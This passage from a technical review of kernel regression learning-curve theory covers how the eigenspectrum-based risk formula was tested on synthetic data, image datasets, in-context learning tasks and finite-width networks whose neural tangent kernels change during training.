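This argument is weaker than it looks, because the rate assumes inputs that fill all d dimensions, and images occupy a much smaller set. The rate also describes the limit of large n at fixed d, which no dataset approaches when d is 784. At realistic sizes, the staircase of the previous section is a better guide. On a high-dimensional sphere, the initial function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has about 82% of its power in degrees 0 and 1, 16% in degree 2 and 2% above that. With 60,000 examples, which is about d^1.65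 for d = 784, training removes the 82% in degrees 0 and 1 and leaves most of the rest. A random start then adds a roughly constant error of up to 18% of the initial output's mean square, and making the initial output ten times smaller reduces that error a hundredfold.

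## Tests on kernel regression with synthetic and image data

The theorems guarantee the average-case formula only in a limit or with wide margins of error, so experiments are needed to test its accuracy on real datasets. Kernel regression is the natural first test, because a mismatch there cannot come from a network's finite width or from features that change during training.

### The testing procedure

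The formula needs the eigenvalues λ_i and the target coefficients v_i, which nobody knows exactly for a distribution of photographs. Bordelon et al. and Canatar et al. therefore treated a finite dataset of M labelled images as the entire distribution, with each image equally likely. The test has four steps.

1. Compute the M-by-M Gram matrix of all the images and diagonalise it. Its eigenvalues divided by M are the λ_i. Its unit eigenvectors multiplied by √M contain the values of the φ_i at the M images.
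2. Project the labels onto the eigenfunctions: v_i = (1/M) Σ_j φ_i(x_j) y_j.
3. Solve the equation for κ at each n and calculate the predicted risk.
4. Train the kernel on many random subsets of n images, average the measured errors, and compare them with the prediction.

With several classes, each class has its own output, whose target is 1 for images of that class and 0 for all others. The total error is the sum of the errors of these regressions.

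The procedure has no free parameters, so a match between the two curves is evidence for step 3, which replaces the eigenfunction values at a random subset of images with Gaussian numbers. But the procedure is circular as a forecast, because its first two steps use every image and label, including those on which step 4 measures the error. Anyone with M labelled images could train on n of them and test on the rest, which takes less computation than diagonalising the full matrix.

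An extreme kernel shows a second problem. Let K(x, x′) be 1 if x and x′ are the same image and 0 otherwise. Regression with this kernel predicts the right label for every training image and zero for every other image. On the dataset of M images, all M eigenvalues equal 1/M, and the formula without a ridge gives a risk of 1 − n/M for a target of power 1. This is exactly the average error over the dataset, because a fraction n/M of the images are training images. With 4,000 training images out of 8,000, theory and experiment both give an error of 0.5, but the error on fresh images would be 1 however large n is. A finite dataset can therefore stand in for the real distribution only while n is much smaller than M.

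### The first experiments

On synthetic data, the eigenvalues can be calculated in advance instead of estimated from the data, which avoids circularity. Bordelon and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from a sphere and used the NTK of a four-layer ReLU network without biases. Their targets were sums of kernel functions centred on random points, with random signs, so they could compute the error at each spherical harmonic degree exactly. Averaged over 50 training sets, the error at degree k started to fall once the number of training examples, n, reached roughly the number of harmonics of that degree, and the measured curves followed the predicted ones. With more input dimensions or a larger ridge, the error started to fall at a larger n.

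They also tried a wide Gaussian kernel on normally distributed inputs in 20 dimensions, where the eigenvalues have a closed form. With a small ridge, the error dropped sharply near n = 20 and n = 210, which are the numbers of eigenfunctions of degree 1 and degree 2. A larger ridge made both drops less sharp.

Canatar and colleagues ran simulations with 800 independent Gaussian features, and the results closely matched the formula, including the double-descent peak. These features satisfy the Gaussian-features assumption by construction, so the match only tests the calculation. Their simulations with a Gaussian kernel on a sphere in 100 dimensions are a harder test because the harmonics there are not independent. Averages over 100 to 300 training sets again followed the theory.

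Bordelon and colleagues applied the four-step procedure to 8,000 MNIST digits with the NTK of a three-layer network. The predicted and measured total errors agreed, and the error fell faster in groups of directions with larger eigenvalues.

Canatar and colleagues then tested the formula on the two pairs of digits from their task-model alignment example, which have similar eigenvalues but different alignment. With the NTK of a two-layer network, the error fell faster for zeros and ones than for eights and nines, and the formula reproduced both curves over 50 trials. A plot of the images along the top two kernel components shows the reason, with zeros and ones in well-separated groups and much more overlap between eights and nines. However, the theorem that ranks targets by their cumulative power assumes a single input distribution, and the two pairs consist of different images. The comparison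 therefore illustrates task-model alignment but does not test that theorem.

A separate experiment used a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with and without added label noise of variance 0.5. The two datasets again had similar eigenvalues and very different alignment. With noise, the error rose to a peak before it fell. Separate measurements of bias and variance, made by retraining on 150 random subsets, showed that the bias fell throughout, so the variance alone produced the peak. This is better evidence for the theory than a match on clean labels, because the theory had to predict two curves of different shapes, not just their sum.

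### Estimating the risk from the training set alone

Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, got rid of the full dataset by not estimating the eigenfunctions at all. Their estimate of the test risk is

n ‖(K + δI)⁻¹y‖² / (tr (K + δI)⁻¹)²,

which is the generalised cross-validation formula from the section on high-dimensional inputs, with κ written out. For a positive ridge, an equivalent form is easier to read:

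estimated risk = training error / (1 − S/n)²,

where S is the sum of the learnabilities on this training set. If 100 examples have learnabilities that add up to 50, the test risk should be about four times the training error.

Ordinary cross-validation gives almost the same expression without any theory of eigenfunctions. If we remove example j, train on the other n − 1 and predict the missing label, the error is exactly the j-th entry of (K + δI)⁻¹y divided by the j-th diagonal entry of (K + δI)⁻¹. The leave-one-out estimate is the average of these squared errors, and replacing each diagonal entry with the average of all the diagonal entries gives the formula above. The reciprocal of a diagonal entry is δ + φᵀGφ, the same denominator that Bordelon and colleagues averaged separately in deriving the average-case formula. Both results therefore rely on this quantity being nearly the same for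 all inputs.

Jacot and colleagues tested the estimator on two tasks with labels of 1 and −1: separating sevens from nines in 2,000 MNIST images, and telling signal from background in 1,000 particle collisions from the Higgs dataset. They measured the actual risk on another 1,000 examples. The estimates stayed close to the measured risk for Gaussian kernels, Laplace kernels and kernels based on the sum of absolute differences, with many widths and ridges. With only 100 or 500 MNIST images, the estimates were right on average. With 200 images, using the estimator to choose the kernel width and ridge gave the lowest test error, as did four-fold cross-validation. Maximising the likelihood, as Gaussian-process practitioners often do, tended to give ridges that were too large.

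These tests are not circular, because no test label enters the estimate. But they are weaker evidence for the spectral theory than they look, because leave-one-out errors are informative for any input distribution, whether or not the features are Gaussian. The estimator also applies only to the current sample size n, so it cannot show how much ten times as many images would help.

The original proof assumed Gaussian features, and its error bound is small only if the ridge δ is much larger than √n times the sum of the eigenvalues. With 2,000 examples and eigenvalues that sum to 1, that means a ridge well above 45. Misiakiewicz and Saeed later replaced the Gaussian assumption with conditions on the eigenfunctions and covered a range of ridges that includes zero.

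### Eigenfunctions from the data covariance

Predicting a whole learning curve without diagonalising a kernel matrix requires a formula for the eigenfunctions on real data. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, proposed one for rotation-invariant kernels, which include the NTK of every fully connected network. The formula uses mainly the covariance matrix of the inputs, which describes how much the data vary in each direction and can be computed without labels.

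Let the inputs have mean zero, let γ_1 ≥ γ_2 ≥ … be the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, and let z_1, z_2, … be the matching principal components, each rescaled to variance 1. On a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input, the kernel depends only on the inner product x · x′ and has an expansion

K(x, x′) = Σ_ℓ (c_ℓ/ℓ!) (x · x′)^ℓ.

The approximation has one eigenfunction for every choice of whole numbers k_1, k_2, …, with total degree k = k_1 + k_2 + …:

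φ = h_{k_1}(z_1) h_{k_2}(z_2) ⋯, λ = c_k γ_1^{k_1} γ_2^{k_2} ⋯.

Here h_k is the Hermite polynomial of degree k. These polynomials are orthonormal for a standard Gaussian variable. The first four are h_0 = 1, h_1(z) = z, h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. The kernel affects only the numbers c_k, so all rotation-invariant kernels have approximately the same eigenfunctions on a given dataset.

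For a Gaussian kernel of width ω, c_k is proportional to 1/ω^(2k). If ω = 2 and the two largest covariance eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.1, then the kernel eigenvalues relative to that of the constant function are 0.05 for z_1, 0.025 for z_2 and 0.00125 for the product z_1z_2. A minor component with covariance eigenvalue 0.004 has a relative kernel eigenvalue of only 0.001. The kernel therefore learns the product of the two main components from fewer examples than this minor component. On a uniform sphere, by contrast, a Gaussian kernel learns every function of degree 1 before any of degree 2.

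The one-dimensional case shows where the Hermite polynomials come from. If the Gaussian kernel is much wider than the data, it is nearly an inner product of the features 1, x/ω, x²/(√2ω²) and so on, each much smaller than the one before. The constant has the largest eigenvalue, and x has the next largest. The third eigenfunction is x² with its overlap with the constant subtracted. For Gaussian inputs with variance γ, this is proportional to x²/γ − 1, the second Hermite polynomial, and its eigenvalue is proportional to (γ/ω²)². The same steps give different polynomials for other input distributions, such as Legendre polynomials for uniform inputs.

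A Gaussian kernel on Gaussian inputs has an exact solution, so the approximation's error can be checked. If ω² is 100 times the variance of the data, each eigenvalue is 0.0098 times the one before, against 0.01 in the approximation. If ω² is ten times the variance, the ratio is 0.084 instead of 0.1. The discrepancy compounds with the degree, so in this second case the exact eigenvalue at degree 3 is about 60% of the approximate one.

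Karkada and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian inputs in any number of dimensions, the approximation becomes exact for a Gaussian kernel as its width goes to infinity, and for any kernel of the form Σ(c_ℓ/ℓ!)(x · x′)^ℓ as the ratios c_(ℓ+1)/c_ℓ go to zero. In both limits the kernel becomes almost constant, but the theorems give the correct relative sizes of the remaining eigenvalues, on which learning depends.

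### Predictions for images

Photographs are not Gaussian, so Karkada and colleagues tested whether they are close enough for the approximation to work. They first compared the approximate eigenvalues and eigenfunctions with those of numerically diagonalised kernels. They grouped the eigenfunctions by eigenvalue and measured the overlap between groups, because individual eigenfunctions with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix freely. The approximate and numerical results agreed well for a Gaussian kernel on CIFAR-5m (millions of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10), a Laplace kernel on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a ReLU NTK on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

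Predicting a learning curve also requires the target's coefficients. These are known for a synthetic target, such as a single Hermite polynomial of the principal components. For real labels, Karkada and colleagues estimated them from 80,000 labelled images and 30,000 polynomials. They made the polynomials orthogonal to one another on the sample, starting from the lowest degrees. Simple projection worked poorly because the polynomials overlap slightly on real images, so it counted the overlapping parts more than once. They treated the power that no polynomial accounted for as noise. The same coefficients work for every rotation-invariant kernel.

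With these inputs, the average-case formula closely predicted the measured test errors on tasks that included separating vehicles from animals in CIFAR-5m and even digits from odd ones in SVHN. For polynomials of ImageNet images, the theory also predicted how many examples a Laplace kernel needs to reduce the error to 0.5, including the constant factor. A model that kept the images' dimension but gave them equal variance in all directions was badly wrong, so accurate predictions require the covariance.

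In one comparison, Karkada and colleagues predicted the same learning curve by diagonalising a kernel matrix of 25,000 images. That prediction became worse as the number of training examples approached 25,000, as expected when a finite dataset is used to approximate a distribution. The Hermite prediction did not have this problem, but it still requires many labels when the target is real, so it cannot forecast performance before labelled data is collected. This limitation does not apply to synthetic targets.

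The test also combines two different Gaussian assumptions. The theory treats the inputs as Gaussian to find the eigenfunctions, then treats the eigenfunctions' values as independent Gaussian numbers to compute the test error. The second assumption contradicts the first, since z_1 determines z_1² − 1 and the two are therefore not independent. If the predicted learning curve matches the measured one, this suggests that both assumptions are harmless for that task or, less plausibly, that their errors cancel.

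### Where the approximation breaks

Karkada and colleagues looked for failures and found three causes.

The first is a kernel that is too narrow. On Gaussian data whose largest covariance eigenvalue was 0.83, the approximation broke down once the width of a Gaussian kernel fell to about 1. The terms of the expansion then shrink too slowly for the lower degrees to settle first. On CIFAR-5m, reducing the width from 8 to 2 made the predictions inaccurate mostly for high-degree polynomials, in line with the compounding error in one dimension.

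The second is inputs that vary too much in length. The approximation uses the kernel's values on a single sphere, which is a poor guide if the inputs lie far from that sphere. For Gaussian data, the variance of the squared length, relative to the square of its mean, is 2/D, where

D = (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i²

is a measure of effective dimension. (Donhauser and colleagues used a different one, the total variance divided by the largest.) The Gaussian kernel is smooth everywhere and worked even at low D. The Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK are not smooth where x = x′, and for them D matters. A value of about 20 was usually enough for the Laplace kernel. Karkada and colleagues found the NTK particularly sensitive to a low D, and they compared its eigenfunctions with the approximation at a D of about 40.

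For the same two kernels, the numbers c_ℓ eventually grow so fast that the approximate eigenvalues increase with the degree and the sum diverges. Karkada and colleagues cut the expansion off at a degree between 5 and 10 and added the missing eigenvalues to the ridge. For the Laplace kernel and the NTK, they also had to partly equalise the variances of the principal components and rescale each image to the same length. Without the rescaling, the Laplace kernel's predictions for real labels failed.

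These limits matter most for the NTK, the kernel that describes wide networks. The test of its learning curve used synthetic targets on preprocessed images, while the evidence on real labels comes from Gaussian and Laplace kernels. The NTK test also used a bias variance four times the weight variance. Large biases make the c_ℓ fall faster, much as a larger width does for a Gaussian kernel. Many networks start with small or zero biases, and in the two-layer case without biases c_3 is exactly zero, one of the gaps at odd degrees described earlier.

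The third cause is data that are too far from Gaussian. With a Gaussian kernel, the agreement became steadily worse from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, MNIST, and a table of mushroom characteristics. The theory fit the simplest datasets worst because a principal component of complicated images sums many small influences and tends to look Gaussian, while one of a simple dataset can have separate clusters. Karkada and colleagues offer no measure of how close to Gaussian the data must be. The full-dataset procedure worked well on MNIST, so the error there comes from the formula for the eigenfunctions, not from the step that predicts test error from them.

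### In-context learning as kernel regression

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, took the same approach to a problem whose inputs are far from Gaussian. In-context learning is a model's ability to infer a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. In their version, a task is a vector β with d entries. Each input, or context, consists of L pairs (x_i, y_i), where y_i = β · x_i plus noise, followed by an unlabelled vector x_(L+1). The kernel treats this whole list of (d + 1)L + d numbers as a single input and must predict the missing label.

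The training contexts come from only T different tasks. The best predictor for them averages the T task vectors, giving far more weight to those that fit the context's L pairs well. This "memorising" predictor is the function that the kernel's training labels represent, and it does badly on a new task. The best predictor for new tasks is ridge regression on the L pairs. The puzzle is why a model trained on a fixed set of tasks would come close to ridge regression.

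The eigenfunctions supply an answer. Turnbull and Simon built them as in the earlier work, by taking polynomials of increasing degree and removing the overlap with lower degrees, but with averages over the actual contexts in place of the Gaussian ones. The memorising predictor has power only at odd degrees. Its part at degree 1 applies the mean of the training tasks to x_(L+1). At degree 3, the main function is

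(Σ_i y_i x_i) · x_(L+1),

minus the part that the mean task already explains. For a long context, Σ_i y_i x_i is nearly proportional to β, whether or not β is one of the training tasks. The kernel therefore does something close to regression on the pairs once it has learned degree 3. Higher degrees depend on finer statistics of the training tasks, such as their skewness, and pull the prediction towards the memorised vectors. Generalising to new tasks is, on this account, an incomplete fit of the memorising function.

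The theory also explains why this takes so much data. About L²d²/2 quadratic functions of the context have larger eigenvalues than the useful degree-3 function, so by the conservation law they take up learnability first, even though the target has no power in them. With L = 7 and d = 5, this uses about 600 examples. Even when fully learned, the main degree-3 term recovers only a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the task vector, or 54% in this case.

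For these values of L and d and 16 training tasks, Turnbull and Simon measured the error with up to 50,000 contexts, and it matched the theory on both the training tasks and new ones. The error on new tasks needs an extended formula because the eigenfunctions are orthonormal only for contexts from the training tasks. On other contexts, the errors along different eigenfunctions overlap, so the total is no longer a sum of separate terms. To reach the later stages with fewer examples, they used a modified Gaussian kernel without the even degrees, which are useless here. The predicted rise in error on new tasks still lay largely beyond the range of the kernel experiments, and the theoretical curves extend to 10¹² contexts. In a smaller problem, they replaced the kernel with a network with a frozen random hidden layer, which takes less compute, and the error on new tasks rose after roughly ten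 million contexts.

With d = 1, the average-case formula failed near the double-descent peak. Turnbull and Simon trained a Gaussian kernel on contexts with L = 8 and four training tasks, then repeated the experiment with artificial Gaussian features that had the same means and covariances, for which the formula predicts the same error. The error with Gaussian features matched the prediction at every n. The error with real contexts matched it at most sample sizes but was clearly higher near the peak, most visibly with a small ridge. Turnbull and Simon saw no such failure for d above 1.

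This comparison isolates the Gaussian-features assumption better than any of the image experiments, because the eigenvalues and target coefficients are identical in the two runs. It also shows that having many input numbers is not enough to make the assumption safe. A context with d = 1 and L = 8 contains 17 numbers, but each y_i is x_i multiplied by one of four slopes, plus noise. The discrepancy appears near the peak, as expected, because the error there depends heavily on the smallest eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, which are sensitive to details of the features that means and covariances leave out.

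## Tests on trained networks of finite width

Kernel regression experiments don't test whether a trained network matches kernel regression. A finite-width network can depart from the infinite-width prediction because its kernel at initialisation is random and differs somewhat from the limit, and because the kernel can change during training. The first tests on networks used small training sets and found little sign of either effect, but later tests with more data found both.

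### Networks that follow the kernel

Bordelon and colleagues trained ReLU networks on targets built from spherical harmonics of a single degree. In the main test, the inputs had 30 dimensions and the network had one hidden layer of 10,000 units. Over 25 trials, the network's average test error matched both kernel regression with the NTK and the average-case formula. A four-layer network with only 500 units in each hidden layer also followed the formula. This network started to learn degree 2 only after about 200 examples and did not learn degree 4 at all in the range tested.

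When the target has a single degree, the total test error is the error that this degree causes, E₀(1 − L)² times its power. These experiments therefore test the error each degree causes separately, but they do not show which directions the error ends up in. Bordelon and colleagues also used a target with many degrees (the output of another random network) and a set of 8,000 MNIST digits. The total error matched the theory in both cases.

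Simon and colleagues measured both error and learnability, which gives the average learned coefficient directly. Their networks had four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets were eigenfunctions on a circle of 256 points, a hypercube and a sphere, along with pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Learnability and test error agreed with the formula in all settings. For the synthetic targets, they plotted the measured learnability against λ_i/κ, using training sets of 8 and 64 examples. The points from all three domains fell on the single S-shaped curve that the theory predicts. Error on eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues also rose from the first training examples, as predicted.

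One of their experiments comes close to testing where the error is located. On the circle, the mean squared gradient of a function is the sum of its squared coefficients, each multiplied by the square of its frequency. Predicting it for the trained network requires

E[v̂_i²] = L_i² v_i² + L_i² × risk/n

in every direction, including those where the target has no power. The measured gradients matched the prediction. This is still a check on a weighted sum and not on each direction separately, but the total test error alone would not have revealed a wrong distribution of the variance over frequencies.

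For the image tasks, Simon and colleagues avoided part of the circularity described in the previous section. They estimated the eigenvalues and target coefficients from a pool of about 10,000 training images, but measured the error on separate test images. The formula predicts the average error over the whole pool of M images, n of which are in the training set, so they solved

M × (predicted error) = n × (training error) + (M − n) × (error on other images)

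for the last term. For the extreme kernel that only recognises images it has already seen, the corrected prediction is 1, as it should be. The prediction still requires a large labelled pool.

Simon and colleagues repeated the hypercube test in eight dimensions with widths from infinity down to 20. In the main text they report good agreement with the theory even for narrow networks, but in the appendix they describe the predictions only as informative down to width 50, which is the safer reading. The network learned low-degree parities better than high-degree ones at every width, so spectral bias is more robust to narrow width than the exact error predictions are.

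### Conditions that favoured agreement

These experiments were close to the conditions of the theorems. The circle and the eight-dimensional hypercube each have only 256 possible inputs, so a width of 500 exceeded the size of any possible training set. Even the network of width 20 had about 1,400 weights. Bordelon and colleagues aimed for a width of about ten times the size of the largest training set in their networks with one hidden layer.

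Both groups also used squared loss and the NTK scaling of the weights, and trained until the training error was almost zero. Simon and colleagues subtracted the network's initial output, which removes the extra error caused by random initialisation. They used learning rates of 0.1 or 0.5 because training at higher rates was faster but tended to give results that matched the theory less well. Later experiments measured this effect.

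The choice of targets also mattered. Bordelon and colleagues built each single-degree target as a sum of thousands of terms centred on random points of the sphere, so a network could gain little by concentrating on a few input directions. Such concentration is one of the main ways a changing kernel can help.

The ResNet experiments on the deep bootstrap and on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images met few of these conditions, but neither set compared a network's error with a number calculated from its own NTK.

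### Kernels taken from ResNets

A partial test on realistic architectures is to run kernel regression with the kernel of a finite network. This kernel, the empirical NTK, is the inner product of the network's gradients at one setting of its weights. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed it for residual networks with 18 to 101 layers, some at random initialisation and some after training on ImageNet. They then used these kernels on other image datasets, including CIFAR-100.

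Generalised cross-validation estimates the test risk without using the eigenfunctions. Over a wide range of training-set sizes and ridges, more than 90% of its estimates were within 0.09 of the measured risk, in both absolute and relative terms.

Their estimates of learning-curve exponents depend more on the spectral theory. If λ_i falls as i^(−b) and v_i² as i^(−a), the noise-free error should fall as n^(−(a−1)). The Gram eigenvalues converge too slowly to give b directly. Wei and colleagues instead estimated b from the growth of tr(K⁻¹), which is approximately 1/κ and so increases as n^b. They estimated a from the growth of yᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y. In the notation used here, some of their results are:

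| Dataset and kernel | b | Predicted exponent a − 1 | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random ResNet-18 | 1.54 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 1.27 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, random ResNet-34 | 1.48 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 1.26 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Pretraining makes the eigenvalues decay more slowly, contrary to the common idea that it reduces data to a few dimensions. A flatter spectrum alone would spread learnability over more directions, but the error falls much faster with n because pretraining places more of the target's power in the leading directions. On CIFAR-100, halving the squared error takes about 270 times as many examples with the pretrained kernel and would take about 2⁷¹ times as many with the random kernel, which is unattainable in practice.

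Wei and colleagues also found that bounds based on the kernel norm can grow with n while the test error falls. This happened with √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n) for a random ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Apart from a factor of √2, this expression is the leading term of Arora and colleagues' bound.

Training all the weights of a pretrained ResNet gave a lower classification error than regression with its kernel, so the results above don't show that trained ResNets behave like kernel regression. On CIFAR-100, the error was 15.9% for the trained network and 19.0% for kernel regression. On Food-101, a dataset of food photographs, the errors were 15.3% and 21.3%. Kernel regression still achieved most of the network's improvement over regression on the last layer's activations, which had errors of about 34% on both datasets.

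The average-case theory could apply here because pretraining used different images and labels, so the kernel was fixed without using the CIFAR-100 training set. A network that changes its kernel while fitting the training set does not meet this condition.

### Networks that need fewer examples than their kernels

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared networks with their own kernels on larger datasets. Their main task was separating dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, using a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer and up to 64,000 training images. To make the test fair to the kernel theory, they used NTK scaling and squared loss, and trained the network and its kernels with the same optimiser settings. They stopped each model at its lowest test error.

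They fitted the share of misclassified test images with A(1/n + α)^β, where α allows the curve to level off. The exponents β were:

| Model | Exponent β |
|---|---|
| Network, learning rate three times the standard one | 0.333 |
| Network, standard learning rate | 0.307 |
| Network, learning rate 10 times smaller | 0.262 |
| Network, learning rate 1,000 times smaller | 0.204 |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 |
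| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 |

Before the curves level off, halving the error takes about 10 times as many images for the standard network, 26 times as many for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times as many for the empirical kernel. A second task, deciding whether a photographed house number is odd or even, gave similar exponents of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.19, in the same order. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with full-batch gradient descent, removing momentum or training to convergence changed the network's exponent only slightly. Subtracting the initial output barely changed the network's error.

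When the learning rate is 1,000 times smaller, the network's exponent falls to a value between those of the two kernels. Much of the disagreement on images may therefore come from step size rather than finite width. Vyas and colleagues could not settle this, because repeating the experiment at several widths required too much computation and it was unclear whether even their smallest learning rate had reached the gradient-flow limit.

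They could reach it on a small synthetic problem. Each input had 30 coordinates, equal to random signs z_1, …, z_30 plus Gaussian noise, and the label was z_1z_2. As the learning rate fell, the test error levelled off below both kernels' errors, although higher learning rates gave even lower error. So networks of finite width can beat their kernels even under gradient flow, at least on this task.

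The conservation law suggests why this task is hard for a fixed kernel. The infinite-width NTK of a fully connected network treats all 435 pairs of coordinates alike, so the function for each pair can have a learnability of at most n/435 on average, or 23% with 100 examples. A network that changes its kernel can concentrate on the relevant pair.

With 4,000 images of dogs and horses, the empirical kernel's error fell steadily toward that of the infinite-width kernel as the network widened. The network's own error fell at first, then rose toward the same value. Networks with 16 and 1,024 channels had nearly the same exponents, 0.276 and 0.279, so even the wider one was far from the kernel regime. Most practical networks also have a width far below n, where equivalence with a kernel is not guaranteed.

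These experiments show that kernel regression is the wrong model for these networks once the training set is large. This is not evidence that the average-case formula is wrong about kernel regression, because the experiments measure classification error, which the formula does not directly predict.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* that the size of the gap depends heavily on the target. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, the network's learning curve followed that of its NTK up to about 10,000 images. On two kinds of synthetic target, the network's error fell below the kernel's after about 1,000 examples and became orders of magnitude smaller. One kind depends on the input through only a few directions, and the other consists of "staircase" functions such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, in which each product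 multiplies an earlier term by another coordinate. A network can learn x_1 first and then use it to find x_1x_2, whereas a fixed kernel gains nothing from having learned x_1.

The CIFAR-10 result helps reconcile the early and late experiments. If the network and kernel differ little on images until n reaches the thousands, they will agree in a test with a few hundred images, whether or not the kernel later starts to change.

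### How the kernel changes during training

Vyas and colleagues extracted the empirical NTK from a network at different times during training and used it for kernel regression on the same 64,000 images. For the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data, the extracted kernel hardly changed and the network behaved like regression with its initial kernel. After that, the network no longer behaved like this regression, and kernels extracted later gave steadily lower test error.

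Earlier studies had described a rapid change in the first few passes followed by a much slower phase. Vyas and colleagues saw no slowdown on logarithmic axes, at least until the training error dropped below 5% after 32 passes. The two descriptions are compatible because a power law plotted on linear axes looks fast at first and slow later.

The kernel at the end of training contains most of what the initial kernel lacked. Fitting the final kernel of a network trained on n images to those same n images gave almost the same error as the network. Fitting it to n new images also did, so the result does not depend on reusing labels that the kernel has already absorbed. (The second version uses 2n images in total.)

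No single final kernel can replace the initial one in the theory, because the final kernel depends on how much data the network was trained on. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 500 and 1,024,000 images, then fitted each final kernel to 500 images. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew, so the kernel itself kept improving with data. Learning curves for a fixed kernel don't include this improvement. When they froze the kernels obtained from 16,000 and 64,000 images and varied only the number of images used for regression, the learning-curve exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, lower than for the initial kernel. A plausible explanation is that training had already moved the easily learned part of the target into the leading directions, which left less for additional examples to improve.

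A model that also included the second-order term of the Taylor expansion in the weights, fixed at its initial value, still had a worse learning curve than the network. This counts against theories in which the NTK may change but the higher-order quantities that control its change stay constant.

### What happens to the eigendirections

When the kernel moves, the test risk is still a sum of squared coefficient errors in any fixed orthonormal basis. The separate equation for each direction is lost. With unlimited data and the initial kernel's eigenfunctions φ_i as the basis, gradient flow gives

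dv̂_i/dt = −Σ_j A_ij(t) (v̂_j − v_j), where A_ij(t) = ∫∫ φ_i(x) K_t(x, x′) φ_j(x′) p(x) p(x′) dx dx′.

At the start of training, A is a diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ_i. As the kernel changes, off-diagonal entries can appear, and then error along one eigendirection affects learning along another, even with unlimited data.

"Direction i" therefore needs a new definition, and each candidate has a drawback. The initial kernel's eigenfunctions remain a convenient basis for measuring errors, but their eigenvalues no longer determine how fast those errors fall. Along the current kernel's eigenfunctions, each error decays at its own rate at any given moment, but the eigenfunctions rotate during training, which moves error between directions without any learning. The final kernel's eigenfunctions show which functions the kernel weights most heavily after training, but they depend on the training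 inputs and labels, so averaging the error in "direction 5" over training sets would mix errors along different functions.

If the labels influence the kernel, each target produces its own kernel, so the transfer matrix T also varies with the target and the prediction is no longer a linear function of the labels. The learnabilities of different targets then need not add up to n, and the lower bounds that follow from the conservation law no longer apply to the network.

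A toy model shows how a kernel can align with its target. Let the prediction be Σ_i a_i b_i φ_i(x), with trainable numbers a_i and b_i that start at √λ_i and 0. The initial output is zero and the initial NTK has eigenvalues λ_i. Under gradient flow with unlimited data, a_i² − b_i² stays constant, and the eigenvalue of direction i becomes

λ_i(t) = √(λ_i² + 4v̂_i²).

The eigenfunctions stay fixed in this model, but each eigenvalue grows as the network learns the target's component in that direction. Directions in which the target has no component keep their initial eigenvalues. If v_i = 1 and the initial eigenvalue λ_i is 0.01, the eigenvalue rises to about 2 by the end of training. The squared error falls to 0.1 at time 3.4, compared with 115 if the eigenvalue stayed at 0.01. For λ_i = 0.0001, the times are 5.7 and about 11,500. Among directions with the same target coefficient, the network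 still learns those with larger initial eigenvalues first, but by a much smaller margin than if the eigenvalues stayed fixed.

### The predicted order at a different pace

Networks that learn features can behave similarly. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks, each on a single Hermite polynomial of the principal components. The inputs were either Gaussian or CIFAR-5m images, with fresh inputs at every step. They scaled the weights so that the internal features changed substantially during training, and recorded the training time (learning rate multiplied by number of steps) each network took to reach a squared error of 0.1.

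The eigenvalue λ from the Hermite approximation predicted well how long the networks took to reach an error of 0.1, although that approximation describes a fixed kernel. The networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but the time scaled as λ^(−1/2). For a fixed kernel with unlimited data, the error is exp(−2λt), so the time to reach 0.1 is 1.15/λ. A polynomial whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller therefore takes about 10 times as long to learn in these networks and 100 times as long with a fixed kernel.

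So the initial spectrum can still predict which functions are harder even when it no longer predicts how much harder they are. Because the inputs were always new, the experiment does not measure how well the networks generalise from repeated passes through a fixed training set. It also cannot show whether learning one component speeds up learning another, as happens with staircase functions, because each network learned only one polynomial.

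### How far the kernel moves and where

Since a changing kernel can improve generalisation so much, the amount of change might serve as a measure of useful feature learning. Göring and colleagues tested this by training networks on true labels and on shuffled ones. Nothing a network learns from shuffled labels can help on new inputs, so a good measure of useful change should differ between the two cases. Their main measure was 1 minus the centred kernel alignment, a normalised similarity between the initial and final empirical NTKs.

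For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish true from shuffled labels. On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with true labels once the training set reached about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference while hardly changing the test error. A measure that counts how many eigenfunctions of the last layer's kernel the trained network uses also failed to separate the two cases, even though their performance differed greatly. For one network trained on 20,000 examples of a staircase function, the test loss was 0.0000002 with true labels and 6.4 with shuffled ones.

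The spectral split offers one explanation. Consider again the kernel with 10 eigenvalues of 1 and 1,000 of 0.01, with a target that consists of a single eigenfunction from the bottom block. With 100 examples and no noise, the average-case formula gives a risk of 0.99. If that one eigenvalue rises from 0.01 to 1, the risk falls to 0.01. When the eigenfunctions stay the same and have mean zero, the alignment between the two kernels is

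Σ_i λ_i λ_i′ / √(Σ_i λ_i² × Σ_i λ_i′²) = 0.955,

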